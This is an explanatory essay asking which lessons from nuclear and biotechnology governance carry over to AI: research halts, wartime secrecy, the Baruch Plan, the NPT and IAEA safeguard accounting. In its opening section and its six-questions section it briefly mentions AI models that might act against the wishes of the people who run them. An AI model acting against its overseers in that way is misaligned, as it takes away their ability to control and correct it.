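# Nuclear technology, biotechnology and AI: which policy lessons transfer

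## What is being compared, and what it takes for a lesson to transfer

Nuclear technology, biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI) are all dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can be used for great benefit or serious harm, often by the same people with the same equipment. Nuclear technology releases the energy held in the nuclei of atoms, either slowly in a reactor, to make electricity or materials for medicine, or all at once in a bomb. Biotechnology grows or alters living things for a purpose, and methods that help to produce a vaccine can also help someone make a germ more dangerous. AI is software that does work for which people use their intelligence. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that a system that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

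The other reason for the comparison is the scale of the possible harm. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside "pandemics and nuclear war". People fear that AI could lead to disaster in more ways than a bomb or a germ could. A model might help someone build a weapon, or might act against the wishes of the people who run it. Some writers also fear a future in which people survive but AI does everything that others once needed them to do.

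Developers train a modern AI model by running a program over huge amounts of data, and the program adjusts its own internal numbers until its output improves. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Training and running a model both take compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Many of the gravest warnings are about superintelligence, not the models people already use.

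People draw opposite policies from the nuclear comparison. Writing in *Foreign Policy*, Chakravorti (2026) preferred it to the usual comparison with the Industrial Revolution because he saw similar systemic risks and need for coordination. The Trump administration has called American AI development "Manhattan Project 2.0", according to Angry Planet's *The 'AI as Nuclear Weapons' Obsession* (2026), which implies a race to finish first. TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026) reports the analyst's view that if AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons, the private companies that build it cannot expect to decide how governments use it, though he was describing this outcome rather than endorsing it.

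At a panel in Cannes reported in Wodecki's *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons* (2024), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons "ridiculous", arguing that nuclear weapons exist to destroy cities and AI exists to make people smarter. Francesca Rossi of IBM made the more useful point that a nuclear weapon is one application of a wider technology. AI as a whole should therefore be compared with nuclear technology as a whole, including reactors, and nuclear weapons with particular uses of AI.

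### Three claims against stopping research

Biologists halted some gene-splicing experiments in the 1970s, and *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites an account by which laboratories everywhere kept to the halt. So the familiar argument that nobody should stop AI research because nobody stopped nuclear or biological research is only partly right about the history. It also needs another premise, because what people did in the past does not settle what they ought to do next. Three quite different claims can supply that premise.

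One argument is that research cannot be stopped. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, used it when he left Google in 2023. "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", he told the New York Times, calling this the normal excuse (quoted in Prindle Institute's *Should AI Development Be Stopped?*). On this view, restraint by one person or one country changes only who gets there first. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that people who think the race to superintelligence is unstoppable have not yet understood that superintelligence would kill everyone. The page also proposes chips and data centres that regulators can shut off quickly, as operators can shut down a reactor. The reply depends on enough governments coming to share this fear, which people who think the race is unstoppable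 doubt will happen.

Another claim is that stopping research does more harm than it prevents. This claim depends on how large the losses are, regardless of who has the power to impose them. Supporters of a pause can accept that the losses count. A Gizmodo opinion piece arguing for a pause called for AI's lost benefits to be "included in the calculus", and gave faster drug discovery as an example.

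The remaining claim is that rules should apply to the uses of a technology, not to research on it. LeCun and Rossi both took this position in Cannes. They accepted rules for products and deployments, but thought that rules against research could hold back work on making AI safer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar argument in March 2026. According to the summary in Web Directions' *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he compared AI to industrialisation and wanted governments to regulate specific destructive uses, not the whole technology. On the Cannes panel, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause in 2023, argued for restraint. He cited human cloning and openly shared nuclear research as two cases in which humanity had decided that a technology needed careful handling, but Rossi disputed the nuclear parallel.

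Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, as American nuclear power shows. The essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plant until 2023. Builders did finish reactors that were already under way, but new projects all but ceased. An opponent of a halt to AI research can cite this as a warning about lost benefits. But those benefits were lost only because the halt happened, so the same case is also evidence against the claim that a technology cannot be stopped. That evidence is limited, because the halt applied to building power stations while physicists continued their research. The case therefore gives little idea of whether a halt to research would have held.

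A control can also do harm even when some people get around it. Until around the end of the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only the intended reader can recover it. Vermeer judges that the restrictions very likely slowed the spread of strong encryption around the world, but determined users still got it. There is some evidence that American software firms lost sales to foreign rivals, and the weakened "export-grade" versions left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023.

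### Six questions to ask of any lesson

Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found no single model that fits. In his view, the right model depends on how AI turns out. If dangerous AI is costly to build and needs equipment that inspectors can monitor, parts of the nuclear model may work. If it is dangerous and cheap, genetic engineering is the closer guide. He sorted the older technologies by traits such as how high the barriers to entry are and whether there are physical things to control. He classified genetic engineering as not dual-use, but only as it stood around 1975, and he treated biological weapons separately. His traits and the differences that other writers emphasize can be reduced to six questions.

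1. *Does the technology need a scarce, detectable input?* Inspectors can count objects, and they cannot count ideas. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Frontier AI needs advanced chips, which Klyman and Piliero regard as a real likeness: in 2024 they put the American and Chinese share of the world's compute at more than two-thirds. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reply that smugglers already move chips past export controls and that the few firms which dominate the supply will not do so for ever.

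2. *Who holds it, and how many are they?* A handful of holders can bargain with one another and notice who cheats. Governments held nuclear technology from the start. Of the notable AI models of 2023 that Klyman and Piliero cite, firms built 51 and governments two. Holders need not be states for this to matter: Vermeer puts the success of the gene-splicing halt down partly to the small size of the research community.

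3. *Can harmful use be separated from beneficial use?* If it can, a rule can forbid the one and leave the other alone. A country can run a power reactor on imported fuel without ever enriching uranium to bomb grade. Klyman and Piliero find no such dividing line in AI, where the system that writes a firm's mass emails can write disinformation just as well.

4. *Has the danger been demonstrated and agreed on?* People accept costly limits more readily when they believe in the harm. Vermeer thinks a moratorium on AI research, meaning an agreed and temporary halt, unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks, though he allows that an incident which made them plain could change this. Whether a disaster would really bring curbs is itself in dispute. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* points to the public turn against nuclear power; the pessimists whom it answers point to COVID,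 which killed millions and, they say, left governments no more serious about pandemics.

5. *Is the dangerous threshold fixed, or does it fall with time?* Physics sets a floor under the amount of uranium or plutonium in a bomb, so a limit on that material stays meaningful for decades. Better algorithms let developers get more out of the same chips, and a limit on compute grows looser each year unless somebody tightens it. Stewart, one of the specialists in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* (2026), said of the nuclear danger that "it's not an evolving risk".

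6. *Can the thing spread or act without a further human decision?* Where it can, a single lapse may be beyond recall. A bomb stays where its owner leaves it. A germ copies itself. Model weights lie somewhere between, since a person has to copy them, but copying costs next to nothing: *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts the rare materials and complex plant that fission needs with the cheap spread of AI models after release. The same paper also lists autonomous systems that act against their makers' intentions among the mistakes that nobody can undo. On this question biology is a closer relative of AI than nuclear technology is.

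A lesson does not have to pass on all six to transfer. For example, inspecting stocks of material depends mostly on the input and the threshold, while a voluntary halt among researchers depends more on how many researchers there are and whether they agree about the danger.

### Reasoning from one history

The fullest survey of the nuclear comparison is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by the political scientist Sophia Hatz (2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear past. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy papers, then followed up their reference lists. She included works whose main purpose was to address AI risk or governance and that drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defines to include the wider Cold War. She excluded works that discussed the comparison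 without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations. Writers who think nuclear history has no lessons for AI were unlikely to produce work that met these criteria, so the count of 43 does not show how many scholars find the comparison sound.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas: the early development of a transformative technology and the first attempts to govern it; international security and strategy; international institutions and agreements; and domestic safety regulation. Authors who write about institutions often consider an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, and most stress its limits. By contrast, Hatz finds the work on domestic safety "quite optimistic". One idea in that work, taken from reactor regulation, is to require developers to show that certain risks stay below a level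 set in advance, instead of requiring regulators to prove danger.

Hatz's central finding is that the comparison can be useful without supplying a template. It can supply concepts. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, combined the theories of nuclear arms races and patent races. In their model, spending on safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. The comparison can also supply warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. And it can make bolder options easier to take seriously. Since governments once seriously discussed handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body, a similar proposal for AI is at least not absurd. Hatz argues that differences between the technologies can also provide warnings, because we can learn from why a nuclear policy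 would fail for AI.

Hatz also reports the limits that her sources admit. The nuclear age happened once, and nobody can rerun it with one decision changed. This makes it harder to justify warnings drawn from that period, as well as proposals to copy its institutions. Hatz's sources blame the failure of the Baruch Plan on Cold War tension, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Someone who blames secrecy will advise AI negotiators to be open, while someone who blames Cold War tension will advise them to wait for better relations, and a single case cannot show which advice is right.

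Critics of the comparison mostly object that AI is unlike nuclear technology, an objection Hatz answers. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian who has written a history of the IAEA, objects instead that the comparison often gets the nuclear side wrong. Her *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* warns against "ahistorical juxtapositions". Klyman and Piliero describe nuclear governance as a response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that the shock convinced world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb, because several founders of the nuclear order thought they could not prevent that spread, and the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to arrive. If she is right, a demonstrated danger helps but is not enough on its own, and people who expect an AI disaster to produce good rules promptly are expecting something that did not happen after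 1945.

*Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's centre for international security (CISAC), raises a related objection. It argues that comparing AI to a sudden nuclear strike draws on early Cold War thinking and leaves out what scientists later learned about nuclear winter, the slow and uncertain chain of effects on climate and food that could follow a nuclear war. It treats nuclear winter as the better parallel for AI's disruption of society. So even people who agree to draw on nuclear history have to choose which part of it to compare with AI.

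Röhrlich's objection matters most for the question of whether harmful use can be separated from beneficial use. Klyman and Piliero treat the line between peaceful and military nuclear work as a fact about the technology. Röhrlich replies that most proliferation crises centered on disagreement about where the line lay, and that states adopted the controls they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones. The lack of an agreed line for AI is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that nobody can draw one. Still, nuclear negotiators could base their line on a physical difference, since a power reactor can run on fuel that is useless for a bomb. Nobody has yet identified an equivalent in a general-purpose AI model.

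## 1939–1946: secrecy among physicists and the failed plan for international control

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to restrict knowledge about uranium before any government tried to control the material. Szilard, a Hungarian then living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A neutron, one of the particles that make up an atomic nucleus, can split a large nucleus in two, a process called fission. In uranium, fission releases energy and two or three neutrons, which may split other nuclei. If each fission causes on average *k* more, the *n*th generation contains *k*ⁿ fissions. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1; *k* is 1 in a reactor running steadily and well above 1 in a bomb. At *k* = 2, about eighty generations would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

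Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction before anyone knew of fission, which the chemist Otto Hahn discovered in Germany in December 1938. He had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war and understood what such a reaction could do. He applied for a patent in 1934 and gave it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, judges that this made very little difference, since the patent played no part when British officials became alert to the possibility of atomic weapons in 1939.

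### Szilard's campaign for silence

News of fission spread in January 1939. Szilard, by then in New York, guessed that Enrico Fermi or Frédéric Joliot-Curie would soon think of a chain reaction. He meant to ask both of them to keep quiet, but a bad cold delayed him. Only he and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of the idea in the previous six years, but now Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it within about a week.

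In March Szilard met Fermi and another physicist, Edward Teller, to decide whether to publish. Fermi wanted to and the other two did not, but after a long argument he agreed to abide by the majority. Ord thinks this was a good way to decide. When any member can publish alone, the most optimistic one in effect decides for everyone, and a vote removes that bias. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi had both thought they were being conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction and to Szilard meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. Ord notices the same confusion in arguments about AI, where developers think it is conservative to expect no surprises and safety specialists think it is conservative to prepare for them.

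Joliot-Curie had no part in that vote. Szilard contacted Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, which refused to keep its work secret and published in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April. The April paper gave the number of neutrons released per fission, which was high enough for a chain reaction. On 29 April the *New York Times* ran an article about the possibility of huge fission explosions. On the same day Germans held a secret meeting on fission, and a secret project in the war office followed at once. Ord sees no way anyone could have contained the news by then. He attributes the resistance to secrecy mainly to scientists' wish to publish their own discoveries. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, opposed secrecy on principle because he thought science had to stay open to rise above national disputes.

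Szilard had more success inside the United States. In May 1940 Louis Turner sent him a draft on how to get explosive power out of the common form of uranium. Szilard saw that the method would make a new element, later named plutonium, which a bomb-maker could separate from uranium by ordinary chemistry. Turner agreed to withhold the paper. That same year Edwin McMillan's group published its discovery of neptunium, the element formed just before plutonium in this process, and other physicists protested. American journal editors began sending papers on uranium to a committee of scientists, which could ask authors to delay publication. Systematic censorship followed, and Ord gives Szilard part of the credit for it.

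### What secrecy hid and what it gave away

Szilard's campaign may have mattered most in the case of graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium can make plutonium for bombs, but it needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they are more likely to cause further fissions. Fermi found that graphite would work, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. German physicists measured graphite incorrectly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and relied instead on heavy water, which is made with a heavier form of hydrogen. German forces captured the world's main heavy-water plant, in Norway, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged it.

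Ord concludes that Fermi's silence "probably forced" this dependence on Norway. The best reason for doubt, which Ord also gives, is that the Germans do not seem to have noticed an accurate measurement of graphite that Soviet physicists published in the *Physical Review* in 1940. They might have paid more attention to Fermi, who had won the Nobel Prize in 1938, but nobody can know. The German project also had other problems. Its physicists stacked uranium in layers until February 1945, when they first tried the more efficient lattice that Szilard had worked out in 1939, and they never argued to their government for a much larger programme.

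A halt in publication can also alert a rival. In the usual account of the Soviet bomb, a young physicist named Georgy Flerov looked through American journals early in 1942, found that the leading fission researchers had stopped publishing, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project. Ord tells the story without naming Flerov and dates it to 1940, which conflicts with that account. If the 1942 date is right, Moscow already had other evidence by then, because the spy John Cairncross had passed on a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941. In that report, British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible.

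In August 1945, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. The first edition contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, a problem the authorities had meant to keep secret, so they cut the sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and realized from the omission that the problem was important.

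Spying and the use of the bomb gave away more than scientific journals did. Spies stole 10,000 typewritten pages of documents, by one Soviet estimate, and historians often reckon that spying saved the Soviet programme a year or two. The attack on Hiroshima then revealed that a bomb was possible, which Ord counts among the most important secrets. Governments had hesitated to spend so much on a weapon that might never work. When Stalin learned in August 1945 that it did, he immediately expanded his programme.

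### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In the summer of 1942 Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the nitrogen of the atmosphere or the hydrogen of the oceans, so that a single test could kill everyone. Oppenheimer took this to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later wrote that it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. The group immediately did further calculations, which convinced its members, including Teller, that a runaway reaction could not happen. It had seemed possible only because Teller's assumptions were very cautious.

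Ord credits the physicists for checking but does not think they checked well enough. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and they were judging a weapon they badly wanted for their own country. He points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954. Scientists at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, predicted a yield of 5 megatons and got three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium was inert. They had spent longer on that calculation than the 1942 group had spent on Teller's question, and they knew more about the physics. Ord would have set up a separate team to redo the work and another to argue against going ahead.

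Compton later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the project if the odds of disaster had come out above about three in a million. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the probability that people would lose control of a superintelligence before they build one, and proposed calling this figure the Compton constant. Teller's colleagues could calculate their answer from a theory of how nuclei react and how hot gas loses energy, but nobody has such a theory of how a future AI system would behave. Any figure would rest largely on judgement, and two companies could reach very different ones from the same evidence. Tegmark's proposal might still be useful if it obliged companies to publish their assumptions so that outsiders could challenge them, which wartime secrecy prevented in 1942.

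### From an international owner to a treaty with punishments

Some of the scientists who had kept the bomb secret from Germany wanted to tell the Soviet Union about it. Bohr proposed this to Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944, hoping to prevent an arms race. Churchill rejected the idea. According to Ord, Bohr won Roosevelt over. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) disagree in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. They write that Bohr left the meeting believing he had made an impression, but that Roosevelt mainly came away thinking Bohr might be a security risk.

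Within months of Hiroshima, such proposals moved into official policy. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and in January 1946 the American secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to work out what the United States should propose there. Oppenheimer led its technical advisers. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 held that inspecting national programmes would not be enough. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all the world's uranium and other nuclear raw material and run the mines, the refineries and every other activity that could lead to a bomb. States would keep only safer work, such as running power stations, under licence. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no country would be left with all of them if the system collapsed. The United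 States would hand over its facilities in stages, with the bombs last.

A technical weakness of the plan was its reliance on "denatured" fuel for power stations, meaning uranium or plutonium mixed with another form of the same element so that it would not readily explode. The advisers admitted that a country could undo this with a large effort. Other scientists called the idea impractical as soon as the report came out, and Zaidi and Dafoe find that later events proved them right. The advisers also left open whether the existing bombs would be given to the United Nations or scrapped, probably on purpose, because Americans disagreed about it.

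President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present a plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's proposal. According to an account by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment. Baruch added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and barred countries from using their Security Council veto to escape it. Baruch's version also returned mining and refining to private firms and required a survey of Soviet resources before the United States revealed anything comparable. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to show both at the start.

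Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union on 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech. Under his proposal, states would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay. Since only the United States had bombs, it would have to disarm first and trust the others. Baruch focused on the veto, which Acheson and Wallace both thought was the wrong issue. If a country broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by war, even if the Security Council's response was vetoed.

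In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions amounted to a veto, because a system of control that left out the Soviet Union would have been pointless. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world's stock of atomic weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

### Why the plan failed

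Many accounts blame how Americans made the policy, and the process did have many faults. Truman chose Baruch to please Congress and soon regretted it. The scientists who might have improved the plan spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home. American officials were also far too confident of their lead, and those who expected to hold a monopoly for decades had little reason to trade it away. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet and American industry to an oxcart and an automobile. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which turned out to be roughly right.

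Others put the failure down to Stalin. After August 1945 he was determined to have his own bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given the project up. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue instead that the Soviet government refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. If so, a fairer offer might have had a chance, though not if Gromyko was right about Stalin.

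Zaidi and Dafoe think that several of these causes would each have been enough to make the plan fail. They add another, which is that any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where the Soviet plants were, and therefore where to bomb. The Soviets had reason to fear this. Several American generals favoured a preventive attack, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which Moscow would accept the Baruch Plan or lose its atomic plants to American bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe admit that historians know far less about the Soviet side than the American one, so the claims about Stalin rest on thinner evidence. The inspection problem is the explanation that applies most readily to other technologies, because it would have existed even with different leaders and a better plan.

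### What three studies conclude for AI

In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, published Katja Grace's study of Szilard. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that people cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology years ahead and successfully reduced the risk, and that Grace set out to check whether this was true. The case seemed relevant to AI because, according to AI Impacts' summary of her findings, the threat was new and people probably expected it to arrive quite suddenly. Hatz reports that Grace found Szilard had limited or ambiguous success at best. His efforts probably helped to bring about the later censorship and made physicists more aware of what their work could lead to, and a few worried AI researchers could hope to achieve as much.

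Ord estimates that even with security as tight as at wartime Los Alamos, key ideas in AI would leak between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He therefore argues that safety work has to proceed alongside work on more powerful AI. Some people have suggested leaving it until just before AI reaches a dangerous level, but that would require a safe lead over rivals. Ord concedes that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages in obtaining secrets, above all a supply of idealistic communists in the right jobs, but he suspects that a belief in open technology could move people to leak in the same way.

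Zaidi and Dafoe are more concerned that secrecy can damage a government's own deliberations and the trust it needs for a deal with others. Ord likewise criticizes the Manhattan Project, where Bush, on Roosevelt's orders, told the scientists not to discuss policy at all. Ord considers this a serious mistake because much of the best thinking about the bomb came from them. But Zaidi and Dafoe show that access to leaders did not guarantee influence. Oppenheimer met Truman but made a poor impression, and he had little influence on policy after the report.

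Secrecy between rivals can also speed up a race. By mid-1943 American scientists knew so little about German progress that some feared an attack with radioactive poison on Allied food supplies, and they began theoretical work on a poison of their own. They dropped it when further analysis suggested the German attack was unlikely. Ord acknowledges that better information could also have sped up the race, since the Germans would very likely have expanded their programme if they had known in 1942 how far the Americans had got.

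The three studies are compatible because they deal with different kinds of secret. A small group can withhold a particular result for a while, and sometimes that may matter, but a government that bases its whole strategy on keeping a lead is likely to be disappointed. Zaidi and Dafoe are a little more hopeful about international control than their account might suggest. They find it remarkable that officials of the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving it up, and they think a sufficiently frightening technology could make such ideas respectable again.

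### Few experts, state control and a shock

Szilard's campaign for secrecy had a chance only because so few people had to agree to it. Three physicists could settle American policy on publishing chain-reaction research in one meeting, yet Joliot-Curie's team in Paris defeated the campaign by publishing its own results. Zaidi and Dafoe describe AI research as international, widely held and public, so anyone who withholds a result today has to consider many more people who could publish it.

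The Baruch Plan was possible because the American government owned the country's nuclear plants, so Truman could offer to hand them over. The Federation of American Scientists, which bomb scientists founded in 1945, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) on a discussion among more than 60 specialists, who saw the dominance of private firms in AI as a basic difference from nuclear technology. The federation puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and current investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion. In 1942 only a government would have paid for the bomb. Some Americans now call for a "Manhattan Project" for AI, but a government that wanted to offer its AI industry up for international control would first have to gain control over companies that already sell AI to much of the economy.

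Zaidi and Dafoe argue that radical plans became acceptable in large part because of the shock of Hiroshima, together with the terrible war that had just ended and a general mood for building new international bodies. Nothing comparable has happened with AI, and they warn that its dangers may not be as obvious before governments have to act. The shock of Hiroshima did not produce an agreement, which supports Röhrlich's doubts about what a shock can do. It gave the negotiators a hearing for about a year, but it also persuaded Stalin to speed up work on a Soviet bomb.

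Zaidi and Dafoe judged that the prospects for international control were in one respect better in 2021 than in 1946, because the great powers knew more about one another and had fewer directly opposed interests than Truman's America and Stalin's Soviet Union. But they saw no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having, whereas a country gains little from more bombs once it can be sure of striking back after an attack, and so eventually has a reason to accept a limit.

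## 1953 onward: nuclear technology shared in return for inspection

Seven years after the Baruch Plan failed, President Dwight Eisenhower brought the United Nations a smaller proposal that avoided the dispute over inspection. By then the Soviet Union also had the bomb. In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) warned that the knowledge would "eventually be shared by others, possibly all others". He asked the nuclear powers to give some of their uranium and bomb material to a new international agency, which would guard it and distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming.

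Eisenhower recommended his plan partly because it could start without a worldwide inspection system and the suspicion that came with one, although people now remember the speech as the origin of nuclear inspection. He expected the first contributions to be small, but hoped that over time contributions would begin to shrink the stock of material available for weapons.

Governments agreed on the IAEA's statute in 1956, and it came into force on 29 July 1957. Under the statute, the agency promotes atomic energy and ensures, "so far as it is able", that its help serves no military purpose. Its inspectors could check projects that the agency had supplied, and others only if the governments concerned asked. The agency was also to spread its stored material among different regions, as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report had proposed for nuclear plants.

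The fuel bank never became important, because countries that exported reactors preferred to deal directly with their customers. Carl Robichaud, a longtime nuclear security grantmaker, writes in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* that this trade sped up the spread of the ability to make bomb fuel. Many countries were soon planning or building plants to enrich uranium (raise its share of uranium-235, the form that fissions most readily) or to reprocess used reactor fuel (extract its plutonium).

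### What each side promised

Neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted many more states to have nuclear weapons, and serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965. They produced the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The treaty allowed the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a weapon before 1967, to keep their nuclear weapons, and barred all other members from having them.

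States without the bomb promise not to make or acquire one, and they accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Under these safeguards, the agency uses accounting and inspection to check that nobody has diverted material to weapons. The five nuclear states promise not to pass on weapons or help others get them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though with no deadline. All parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and those able to help others with it agree to do so.

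France and China joined the NPT only in 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never have. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, which marks a boundary without stopping anyone from climbing over. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) counts 191 parties, but Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that inspectors see only particular items in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected sites that the five recognised nuclear states volunteer.

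### How inspectors count plutonium

Inspectors check a nuclear plant roughly as auditors check a warehouse. The operator records everything that enters and leaves, and periodically takes stock of what is there. Inspectors compare the records with the reports the government has sent in, count items and measure samples for themselves. The difference between the books and the stock is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

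MUF = (opening stock + receipts − removals) − closing stock

The amount of nuclear material unaccounted for should be zero at a plant that handles sealed fuel assemblies. It is hardly ever zero at a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, because some sticks to the equipment or leaves with the waste, and every measurement is slightly off.

Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary lists tricks that inspectors have to expect. An operator might replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection, or take so little at a time that each loss looks like a measurement error.

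The International Atomic Energy Agency measures missing nuclear material against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb, after allowing for losses in manufacture. It sets its deadlines for detecting a loss by how long a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts if it had already built and tested the rest of the bomb.

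| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Usual goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium separated from used fuel | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| Plutonium still in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
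| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

This system is less able to detect losses at large plants. If a reprocessing plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and closes its accounts annually, a measurement error of 1%, the glossary's figure for such plants, leaves an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. That 80 kg is not necessarily missing, but if someone did take 8 kg, the loss would be a tenth of the ordinary error and the annual total would not reveal it.

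Suppose the agency will accept a false alarm 5% of the time and wants to catch 95% of real thefts. To keep false alarms that rare, it must set the alarm at 1.645 times the uncertainty. The true loss must then exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 times the uncertainty, or measurement error will hide it more than 5% of the time. The smallest loss the agency can reliably detect from the accounts is therefore 3.29 times the 80 kg uncertainty, or about 263 kg. Marvin Miller of MIT did the same calculation in 1990 for the plant Japan was planning at Rokkasho and got 246 kg, according to Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* Taking stock every month would lower the threshold, since less plutonium passes through between counts, but with the same percentage error it would still be about 22 kg.

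Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, found that real plants had run into this problem. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, 69 kg of plutonium had gone unaccounted for by 1994, apparently because powder had stuck inside the equipment. The operator refused to cut the equipment open until an outside group made the discrepancy public. It then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and reduced the unaccounted-for amount to below 10 kg. At Britain's Thorp plant, a pipe leaked a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium into the building for months before anyone noticed. The plant's own safeguards staff were the first to suspect a problem, so the accounts did reveal the loss, but far too late to meet a one-month goal.

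Seals and cameras can catch a diversion too small to show up in the accounts, and most nuclear sites are ordinary reactors, where inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. The weakness is mainly in plants that process plutonium in bulk, but it is still serious because those plants produce the material a bomb-maker wants.

### India, Iraq and North Korea

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use and that used heavy water from the United States. The IAEA did not inspect the reactor. India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it called the test a "peaceful" explosion. The CIA had predicted that only one more country could develop nuclear weapons between 1966 and 1976, but a year after India's test it listed ten that might.

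Exporting countries responded with a "trigger list" of equipment they would sell only if the buyer accepted safeguards on it. They also formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets voluntary rules for sensitive exports. Robichaud thinks these controls held up surprisingly well, even against the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold enrichment technology abroad. They worked because a country starting from nothing had few suppliers to buy from.

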